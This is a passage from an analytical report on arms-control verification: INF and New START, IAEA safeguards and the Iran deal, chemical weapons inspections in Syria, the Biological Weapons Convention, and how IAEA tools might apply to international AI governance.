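Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, as the treaty specified, ten years after the two sides had eliminated their declared missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argued that their end left the treaty vulnerable to violation. Some years after inspections ended, Russia developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States judged to have a forbidden range.

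US intelligence found the missile without inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) describes how the Obama administration raised its concerns in several meetings from 2013 on, but Russia denied any violation. In October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission for compliance disputes. By 2018 American officials had told Russia the missile's Russian designation, and the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

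Continued inspections might not have prevented this. The INF inspectors visited declared sites and monitored a former SS-20 plant, so Russia could have developed a new missile elsewhere. But inspections would probably have made the violation more awkward and given American officials more occasions to raise it.

Only monitoring clearly succeeded in this case. Verification also includes judging compliance, and the commission never brought the two governments to agree on the facts. The response failed more clearly, because Russia had years to give up the missile and deployed it instead. Withdrawing from the treaty allowed the United States to build similar missiles, which could in time offset Russia's military gain, but it also ended the ban that verification was supposed to protect.

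This case differed from Krasnoyarsk mainly in what each side stood to gain or lose. In 1988 the United States could withhold a treaty that Gorbachev wanted, but it is less clear what it could have withheld from Russia after 2013. *The INF Treaty* (2019), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, partly blamed the treaty's rigidity. Russia had come to resent a permanent global ban, and the article recommended that future treaties have more flexible procedures for review and for settling disputes. In *After the INF Treaty*, Ryan (2017) thought that the United States was itself close to a violation, if it had not already committed one.

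### Does "militarily significant" excuse violations?

Critics have long suspected that the phrase lets governments overlook cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that officials in the SALT years had treated violations as "irrelevant" because the advantages seemed small. It cited the Soviet SS-25 missile as a militarily significant violation. In 2010 the State Department judged that Russia's potential benefits from cheating on New START were "questionable". The Washington Times (2010) reported that the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked why the United States had spent time and money on the treaty if it expected Russia to violate it. DeSutter added that cheating becomes more dangerous as the permitted numbers fall. She predicted few violations of New START because it allowed Russia to do so much legally.

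Defenders reply that a treaty exists to limit military threats and that verification should protect this purpose. The Mershon Center paper had already argued that the aim was "not to win technical, legal points". The parties also addressed minor breaches. Over 15 years the START compliance commission produced 55 agreements and 40 joint statements, mostly about matters such as how to destroy a missile or what inspectors could see. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought the usual motive for minor breaches was to save money. It also pointed out that START's inspections had already ended in December 2009, so rejecting New START would have left the United States with none.

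The defenders have the better argument about what to verify, because requiring the detection of every breach would have ruled out START as well. But the critics are right that the government deciding whether a violation is significant has a conflict of interest, since it often wants to save the treaty and can raise the threshold after a violation occurs. Settling the procedure beforehand is a partial remedy. In 2010 the committee recommended that the president certify every year that US monitoring could give timely warning of a Russian breakout, and inform the Senate immediately if he concluded that Russia intended one.

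### The end of New START

New START's inspections did not resume after the pandemic. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it also stopped exchanging data and notifications, and the United States did the same in return. That left the United States relying on national technical means. The State Department still judged that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but thought that it "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. A small excess was tolerable by Nitze's standard. It was more troubling that, without inspections, the United States could not establish whether the excess had occurred.

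The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he called for a new treaty instead of an extension. That month the two countries had no binding limits on their nuclear arsenals and were not actively negotiating new ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

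The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States and Russia could each nearly double their arsenals by loading their missiles and bombers to capacity, though it considers a build-up on that scale highly unlikely. While the treaty lasted, America's spare capacity helped make Russian cheating pointless. Now either country can legally use its spare capacity to expand quickly.

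## Nuclear safeguards and the Iran deal: amounts, deadlines and warning time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works mostly in states that have promised never to build a nuclear weapon, so a single bomb would defeat the purpose of its inspections. By contrast, a few hidden warheads could hardly change the balance between two countries that each had more than a thousand. In work the agency calls "safeguards", its inspectors track uranium and plutonium, since no state can make a nuclear weapon without one or the other. With the aim of preventing a first bomb, the agency has set numerical goals for the amount of material whose loss inspectors should notice, how soon they should notice it and how likely they should be to succeed.

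### One bomb's worth of material

The amount is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot ...". For plutonium it is 8 kg. For uranium it depends on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%. Uranium at 20% or above counts as highly enriched, and its significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. Below 20% it is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 1.5 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 5%.

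These amounts include an allowance for material lost during manufacture. They also set the limit of what the regime tolerates, because inspectors plan their work at each facility to detect the loss of one significant quantity or more. A state might try to stay below that level by removing a little at a time, so the IAEA also looks for trends in the amounts that go missing.

The deadlines come from "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA makes the worst-case assumption that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the process and has made all the non-nuclear parts. The detection goals in its 2001 glossary roughly match these times.

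| Material at the start | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

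Used fuel gets a longer deadline because the state must first separate the plutonium from highly radioactive waste. Low-enriched uranium gets the longest deadline because the state must enrich it further.

But for the most dangerous materials, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have bomb components about three weeks before the next one. Paul Nitze's standard for the missile treaties required detection in time to deny the violator the benefit, and by that standard a monthly check could come too late. This case is unlikely under the IAEA's assumptions, because few states would have everything else ready and conversion time leaves out transport and final assembly. But the extra warning time then depends on the state being unprepared, which inspectors may not be able to confirm.

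### How certain inspectors try to be

The IAEA's detection probabilities do not follow from the time needed to make a weapon. The 2001 glossary gives two levels for checks on declared material, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low", and the 2022 edition adds a middle level of 50%. Inspectors use these levels to decide how many containers to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

Here n is the number of containers to check, N is the number in the store, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of containers a diverter would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity.

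Suppose a store has 200 containers, each holding 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Someone diverting 25 kg would have to empty five of them. Inspectors must check 74 containers to have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty. Checking 26 gives them a 50% chance, and checking nine gives them a 20% chance. Because the material would still be missing at later inspections, checking a fresh random sample of nine every quarter would give them a 59% chance of finding the loss within a year.

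The formula assumes that inspectors always notice when a container they check is missing material. A careful diverter would take a small amount from each of many containers, and inspectors would need more precise instruments to detect the loss.

Measurement error matters even more in plants that process liquids and powders, where inspectors compare the operator's books with what they can measure and the two never match exactly. Consider the case of a hypothetical plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty of 5 kg (one standard deviation). If the errors follow a normal distribution, inspectors would notice the removal of 8 kg about 48% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 23% of the time at a 1% rate. The IAEA keeps the false-alarm rate low because inspectors have to investigate each alarm and a false one implies that an innocent state has lost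 bomb material. The 2001 glossary says the IAEA usually sets the rate at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. For inspectors to notice the 8 kg removal 90% of the time at the 1% rate, the plant would have to reduce its uncertainty to about 2.2 kg.

The IAEA acknowledges that the detection probability is low when a plant's throughput is very large or its measurements are poor. Cameras and seals can compensate, since they may reveal the removal itself. The agency calls the deterrent effect of these measures on governments "essentially non-quantifiable".

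### Iraq and the limits of accounting

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material. Better sampling of that material would not have exposed the programme, because Iraq did not need to remove any of it. The 90% in the IAEA's formula is the probability of detecting losses from the declared stock, and does not cover undeclared work, even at the same site.

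The IAEA already had legal authority over undeclared nuclear material, but its inspectors had concentrated on declared facilities. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in a country, whether or not the government has declared it. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 this led to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to adopt.

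A state with an Additional Protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and lets inspectors into more places. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there with clean cloth and send the samples to a laboratory, which can analyse uranium or plutonium particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The results may reveal past activity even if the state has removed the equipment.

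The agency also began to evaluate each state as a whole. Its analysts work out the plausible ways the state could obtain one significant quantity. One path might begin with used fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret plutonium separation at a declared plant and end with metal production at a hidden site. Inspectors then aim to detect at least one step on each path, so they don't have to treat all facilities of the same type alike.

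If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state with both agreements, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The strength of this conclusion depends on how likely the IAEA would be to find signs of a hidden programme if there were one. Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a state has a hidden programme, and that they would find signs of one 70% of the time. Finding nothing would reduce the chance to about 1.6%.

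The IAEA may then reduce inspections at some declared facilities and accept longer detection deadlines. This saves effort in compliant states. But if a state had fooled the agency, the agency would also be checking that state's declared material less closely, and that material could supply a hidden plant.

Another weakness is that the states of greatest concern may not accept the Additional Protocol or may stop applying it, as Iran did. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 and applied it provisionally until February 2006, but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal.

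### A year's warning

Iran reached that deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its central measure was breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer. The Obama administration estimated that the deal would lengthen breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

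IAEA deadlines set how quickly inspectors must notice a diversion. The Iran deal also lengthened breakout time, which is roughly the enrichment work still needed for a bomb divided by the work the state's centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) can do each month. If a bomb's worth of uranium needs 12 units of work and the centrifuges do one unit a month, breakout takes a year. If the state starts with a large stock of partly enriched uranium, with nine of those units already done, it takes three months. The deal therefore limited both the centrifuges and the stock.

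A longer breakout time mainly helps by giving other governments more time to respond. If inspectors notice a violation after one month, a 12-month breakout time leaves 11 months to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare military action, while a two-month breakout time leaves only one. However, the estimate applied to Iran's known facilities, and a secret enrichment plant would have had its own breakout time.

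To obtain that year, the other governments tolerated things they would have preferred to forbid. Iran could keep enriching uranium to 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors, and hold a stock of up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. The main restrictions on centrifuges were to last 10 years, and the limits on the stock and the enrichment level were to last 15 years. If Iran objected to an inspection at an undeclared site, resolving the dispute could take up to 24 days.

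Critics attacked all of these concessions, arguing that the deal legitimised enrichment, that Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then legally shorten its breakout time, and that 24 days would be enough to clean up a site. Wasil and colleagues report a further fear that Iran could secretly invest in its nuclear programme despite the increased monitoring. The Trump administration also objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles or address its role in regional conflicts.

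Defenders answered that Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, and that rejecting a limited programme would probably leave an unlimited one. Some monitoring was to last 20 or 25 years, longer than the limits. Defenders also argued that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove in 24 days. This is a good argument about enrichment, which environmental samples are good at detecting, but a weaker one about computer modelling of a weapon or tests of parts that contain no nuclear material, which leave no uranium to find.

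The 24-day delay was tolerable mainly because breakout would have taken a long time. A 24-day delay would use up about 7% of a 12-month warning, but 40% of a two-month one. The expiry dates are harder to defend this way, because once they passed, Iran could shorten its breakout time without breaking any rule. Defenders of the deal could only hope that relations, or Iran's interest in a bomb, would have changed by then.

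### What happened after the United States left

The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran at first continued to comply, according to the IAEA reports that Wasil and colleagues cite, but later reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified. In a September 2020 briefing quoted by Crisis Group, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that his agency was still verifying that Iran had not diverted its declared nuclear material. After the agency and Iran agreed on access, inspectors had also taken samples at one of two undeclared sites of concern, and they expected to visit the second that month.

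Much of the additional monitoring ended in February 2021. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped giving the IAEA early design information about new facilities. The agency also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuge parts. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had, one of the two figures they needed to estimate breakout time.

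The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its governing board, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, nearly 50 times what the deal would have permitted until 2031. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60%, a level that Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) calls a "short step" from weapons grade. At 60%, that much uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

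On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

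The strikes damaged enrichment plants, but the 60% uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of it before the strikes, but afterwards had only estimates of where the material had been. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should verify highly enriched uranium every month, so by mid-November 2026 they were 17 months behind.

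Two attempts to restore access failed to reopen the enrichment sites. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures. Iran terminated that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted a new resolution on Iran's programme. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect US–Iranian talks that Grossi attended. An interim agreement to end that conflict provided for IAEA supervision and required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium. In The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, Grossi predicted that inspections would follow, while Iran's foreign ministry denied that any inspector visits to the bombed sites were scheduled.

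After the 2025 strikes, Iran let inspectors into some nuclear facilities, including the Bushehr power plant, but not into the enrichment sites, according to The Free Press Journal. Between the attacks of February 2026 and mid-November, inspectors returned only to Bushehr, in June and September. They did not know the location of Iran's fourth enrichment plant. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the 2025 strikes began, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

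In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Council members disagreed about whether to discuss the matter at an October session, where Russia and China voted against the agenda and two other members abstained, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

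Iran says attacks and threats have made normal inspections impossible. It also fears that the United States will use what inspectors find to choose targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian outlet ABNA24. Iran, China and Russia issued a joint statement, carried by Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, demanding credible assurances against further attacks before full verification resumed. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances.

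Even if inspectors do nothing wrong, an enemy can use an accurate declaration to target the places where a state keeps its most valuable material. Governments that expect an attack may therefore prefer to leave others uncertain about that material, even if they have nothing to hide, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish them from governments that are preparing a weapon. So the IAEA's inability to verify Iran's stock does not prove that Iran has diverted any of it.

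The legal rule has meanwhile become stricter. The 2015 deal allowed limited enrichment under close inspection. The IAEA now cites Security Council resolutions that require Iran to suspend all enrichment, but it cannot check whether Iran has done so.

### Scoring a deal that its parties abandon

How successful the Iran deal was depends heavily on the period assessed. Until the American withdrawal, it did well at all three levels of success. Inspectors had the access they needed to monitor the limits, Iran kept to them, and its known facilities were further from producing a bomb's worth of uranium. But the deal's main limits were supposed to last 10 to 15 years from January 2016, and the United States left after little more than two.

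The United States was the first party to leave the deal, and better detection by the inspectors checking Iran's compliance could not have prevented that decision. A regime's score should therefore include its chance of remaining in force. If there is a 10% chance each year that some party leaves, a 15-year agreement has only a 21% chance of lasting its full term. At 2% a year, the chance is 74%. An agreement with slightly weaker inspections but more durable political support might offer more protection over the whole period.

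The withdrawal also weakened Iran's reasons to comply. Sanctions on a state that inspectors report as compliant weaken deterrence much as false alarms do, whatever the reason for the sanctions, because a government that expects punishment either way has little to lose by violating the agreement. In the earlier example based on Avenhaus's model, a one-in-five chance of a false accusation raised the detection probability needed for deterrence to 35%. If the chance of an equally large undeserved loss rises to one in two, the required probability becomes 50%.

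What a deal leaves behind when it collapses also matters. Iran accumulated its 60% uranium after the American withdrawal, as the deal's defenders had warned it might. But it could do so within a few years because the deal had left it with centrifuges and the knowledge to build more, as critics had complained. Nobody can say with confidence whether Iran would have expanded enrichment in the same way once the limits expired. The inspections also left the IAEA with a detailed account of Iran's uranium as of June 2025, which would help inspectors if they returned. That account becomes less useful over time, since Iran could have moved or processed the material.

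A compliance report is therefore a poor substitute for judging whether a deal is succeeding. In 2018 the IAEA could truthfully report that Iran was keeping to the deal while the deal was collapsing. Its inspectors had no mandate to estimate how long Washington or Tehran would stay in it.

### Which IAEA tools might work for AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, whereas proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually concern the institution as a whole. The tools draw on three streams of information: what states report, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news, satellite images and tips from other governments. The IAEA compares the streams, so a state that wants to deceive it has to keep a false account consistent across all of them.

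For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent that could apply to AI model development or computing hardware. She then judged how technically complex it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to implement it and how soon. She describes three tools in detail and rates the overall feasibility of each.

She rates the IAEA's open-source database highest. It searches the web for information about nuclear technology, updates twice a day and labels each item by country and facility. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. An AI version could collect research papers, company announcements, patents and data on chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

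Voluntary reporting comes second, with a medium rating. States can give the IAEA more information than they are legally required to, such as extra trade data, and can report more often. AI developers already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks, and Krawec suggests that they could add misuse incidents, detailed safety test results and participation in outside audits. But the method depends on companies' willingness to disclose, and she expects the threat of legislation to be one of their motives.

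Physical inventories receive the lowest rating of the three. Nuclear facilities must list all their material by type, amount, form and location, and the IAEA checks those lists against its own measurements. The equivalent for a data centre would be a confidential list of its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound but hard to implement soon, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

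These ratings measure how easy a tool is to introduce and give little indication of how well it would catch a violator. Tools that are easier to introduce may well be worse at catching violators. A developer that wanted to hide a project would keep it out of the press and its voluntary reports, whereas an enforced inventory could at least force it to hide hardware or falsify a list. Iran's case shows the risk of relying on the easiest tool. In early 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images gave inspectors a reason to request access but could not show whether the uranium was still inside.

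The analogy is weakest where the IAEA depends on physical measurement. Many of its tools detect radiation or weigh and analyse nuclear material, as Krawec acknowledges. An inspector can measure the uranium in a container and compare it with the declared amount, but counting the chips in a data centre shows how much computing it could do, and the inspector would need other evidence to establish what it had computed. AI also has no agreed counterpart to the 8 kg or the one-month deadline. Krawec notes that verification only really works with formal benchmarks like these, and recommends an international research initiative to help develop them.

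## Chemical and biological weapons: when to verify and when to go without

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which have few uses outside reactors and bombs. Inspectors have no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons, whose ingredients and equipment are also used in ordinary industry. Chlorine is both a common industrial chemical and a poison gas, and a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Governments have banned both kinds of weapon, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate to check compliance, while the Biological Weapons Convention has operated without one since 1975.

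### Three ways to check a chemical ban

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the facilities that made them, and must then destroy both under OPCW supervision. Companies may still make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, so members also declare industrial plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's lists.

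Routine inspections check these declarations. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014. By then it had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. The visits are cooperative. Inspectors compare a site with its declaration and do not search for sites the government left out.

Challenge inspections are supposed to fill that gap. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not. Under *CWC Treaty Article 09*, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, so the accused state has no veto like the one the Soviet Union wanted in the test ban talks. The accused state may still protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons.

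No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and none appears to have done so since. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested one. A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal intelligence, and the accused state may be cleared because it moved the evidence in time. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the OPCW's head noted that its staff have no power to start an investigation themselves. The right to request an inspection may deter violations even if no state uses it, but it did not deter Syria.

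### What Syria declared and what it kept

Syria denied having chemical weapons until 2013. It joined the convention that September, weeks after a chemical attack killed many people in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. A joint OPCW-UN mission had removed the declared weapons by September 2014, and the removed chemicals were all later destroyed abroad. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

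The regime achieved everything it set out to do with the declared stockpile, but the declaration was incomplete. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 issues that inspectors had raised about the declaration since 2014, of which Syria had resolved seven. Some of the other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared.

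The clearest evidence that Syria had kept chemical weapons came from attacks. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024), Fernando Arias recounted that international investigators had identified Syrian government forces as the users of chemical weapons in nine instances. Because this use showed that Syria possessed the weapons, Arias concluded that it had been in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention since joining. Verification completely failed to provide timely warning, because inspectors confirmed the hidden weapons only after they had been used.

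The response was slow as well. In 2020 OPCW investigators blamed Syrian forces for attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights under the convention. The United States had responded faster, with airstrikes in 2017 after a sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun and in 2018 after a chlorine attack in Douma, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

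*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have asked for an inspection in 2018 instead of bombing. An inspection would have tested whether the coalition had chosen the right targets, at least one of which the article considers questionable. But Syria might well have obstructed an inspection. The 2013 decisions had already given the OPCW the right to immediate access anywhere in Syria, but the government still refused to admit the team that identifies perpetrators and one of the lead experts examining its declaration. Between 2018 and 2023, the OPCW cut its presence in Syria and the related costs by more than 80%.

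### After Assad

Inspectors made much faster progress after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government let them in. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. By May 2026 it had visited more than 20 and judged that at least four might have to be declared. If all the suspected locations turned out to have been involved, the original declaration would have covered only about a fifth of the total.

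That month inspectors and Syrian teams found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs and raw ingredients for sarin, according to Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, quoted in The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026). In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that this was the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014.

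The May discovery proves that Syria's declaration was false. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*, a British diplomat also calls it unequivocal proof that Assad had lied about having no active programme after 2014, but empty bombs alone could be leftovers from before 2013. The later attacks are better evidence that the programme was still active. The undeclared weapons also suggest that the inspectors' doubts were justified, contrary to Russia's claim to the Security Council in September that the OPCW had politicised the file and dragged it out for more than ten years (automatic transcript in United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

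Inspectors may never account for everything. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after being reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Land mines and destroyed records also slow the search.

Despite all this, the 2013 agreement probably reduced the danger. Without it, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals would have stayed in a country at war, where the Islamic State group used sulphur mustard three times. The agreement made large-scale chemical warfare harder and removed material that armed groups might have captured. It did not stop smaller attacks. Those attacks were not tolerable just because they left the military balance unchanged, since even one attack on a town is a significant violation of a treaty meant to end the use of poison gas.

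### Why the biological convention has no inspectors

Without inspections, members of the biological convention learned of the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme from defectors. In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, ranging from reading scientific publications to stationing inspectors inside facilities. They judged each measure, alone or in combination, by six criteria:

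- how much information it provides, of what quality, and what it misses
- whether it can tell prohibited activities from permitted ones
- whether it can resolve doubts about compliance
- what technology, materials, staff and equipment it needs
- what it means for finances, law, safety and organisation
- how it affects research, industry and commercial secrets.

Measures that do well on some of these criteria tend to do badly on others. Satellite images expose no trade secrets but cannot show whether a plant makes vaccines or weapons. Samples from inside a plant can identify the organism growing there, but may also reveal a strain that a company spent years developing.

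The criteria include no figure comparable to the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium or its one-month deadline. Such a figure would be hard to justify, because bacteria multiply and a violator could start from a sample so small that no accounting system would detect its loss. VEREX concluded in September 1993 that some of the measures would strengthen the convention and could, to varying degrees, increase confidence that members were complying, but it did not say how much confidence was enough.

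Negotiators then spent 24 sessions, from 1995 to 2001, on a legally binding protocol. It would have created an international organisation to visit declared biological facilities regularly and to investigate suspicious ones. The negotiators disagreed about the scope of the visits and about export controls, and in March 2001 the chairman circulated a 210-page compromise. That July the administration of George W. Bush rejected both the text and the approach behind it, and the negotiations collapsed.

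### Is a weak check better than none?

The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests. A violator could keep its weapons work away from declared sites or hide it behind legitimate research, while honest states exposed their defences against biological attack and their companies' secrets. Governments might then conclude from clean inspection reports that the danger had passed.

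Critics of the decision, including the biologist Matthew Meselson and the arms control analyst Amy Smithson, thought it undermined international efforts against proliferation. It was also hard to reconcile with the US government's own warnings about biological weapons in Iraq. Supporters of such a protocol can add that a violator has to worry about every additional source of evidence, even a poor one.

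Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret programme, and inspections would have a 10% chance of finding signs of it if it existed. A clean report should then lower the estimate only to about 9%. A government that draws this conclusion is slightly better informed, and it becomes falsely confident only if it treats the report as proof of innocence. That is a real risk, since leaders often want a reason to stop worrying, but publishing the estimated detection probability with each report would reduce it.

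Weak inspections can also matter for deterrence. In the earlier example, where a state gained 1 by cheating and lost 3 if others responded, the chance of detection had to exceed 25% to deter cheating, assuming a response was certain. If foreign intelligence alone had a 20% chance of discovering a programme, independent inspections with a 10% chance would raise the total to 28%, which is just enough. If intelligence had only a 5% chance, the same inspections would raise the total to about 15%, and honest states would bear the burden of inspections without deterring anyone.

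The American objection was stronger against routine visits to declared facilities, which a secret programme could avoid, than against investigations of suspicious sites, which could follow up on a defector's report. Yet Syria has since shown that a government can frustrate investigators for years even when they have the right to go anywhere.

### The current talks

As of August 2026, the biological convention still lacked a standing verification regime, according to Daley. A working group has spent four years preparing proposals for a review conference in 2027, and compliance and verification is one of its seven subjects. The group had five negotiating days left after its ninth and penultimate session that August, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). NTI saw the most progress on a mechanism for reviewing developments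 in science and technology, including how often it should report. Delegations remained far apart on transfer controls, where some states want easier access to biological materials and technology and others want to keep the right to refuse dangerous exports. The 2001 negotiators had also disagreed about export controls.

A review of scientific developments could help governments notice new dangers but not determine who was complying. The range of dangers is also growing. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures have to cover threats to agriculture and materiel and risks that AI makes possible, as well as disease in people. Each addition would give a future inspectorate more legitimate activity to sort through.

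### Transparency against security

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for why arms control is rare. As Daley summarises it, a state needs enough transparency to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same transparency can reveal weaknesses for it to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency reassures one side without endangering the other. The problem is worst when states cannot see enough from outside and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on together.

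Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask which technologies create this problem, based on how easily an observer can distinguish a weapon from civilian technology and how deeply the technology is integrated into legitimate industry. A missile silo is large, fixed in place and easy to recognize, so satellites can count silos without revealing anything else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the building around it may hold valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

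In a simple model of how the two properties work, an agreement is worth 10 to each state, and each state insists on at least a 50% chance of catching a violation. If a weapon is hard to distinguish, each visit is less likely to find one, so inspectors need more visits. If the technology is deeply integrated, each visit exposes more secrets.

| Technology | Chance that one visit finds a violation | Secrets lost per visit | Visits needed | Total secrets lost |
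|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, little integrated | 10% | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Hard to distinguish, little integrated | 5% | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Easy to distinguish, deeply integrated | 10% | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Hard to distinguish, deeply integrated | 5% | 2 | 14 | 28 |

With these invented numbers, the agreement's value exceeds the downsides of inspection only for the technology in the top row. More technologies would meet this test if the agreement were more valuable or inspections revealed less.

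### How well the theory fits

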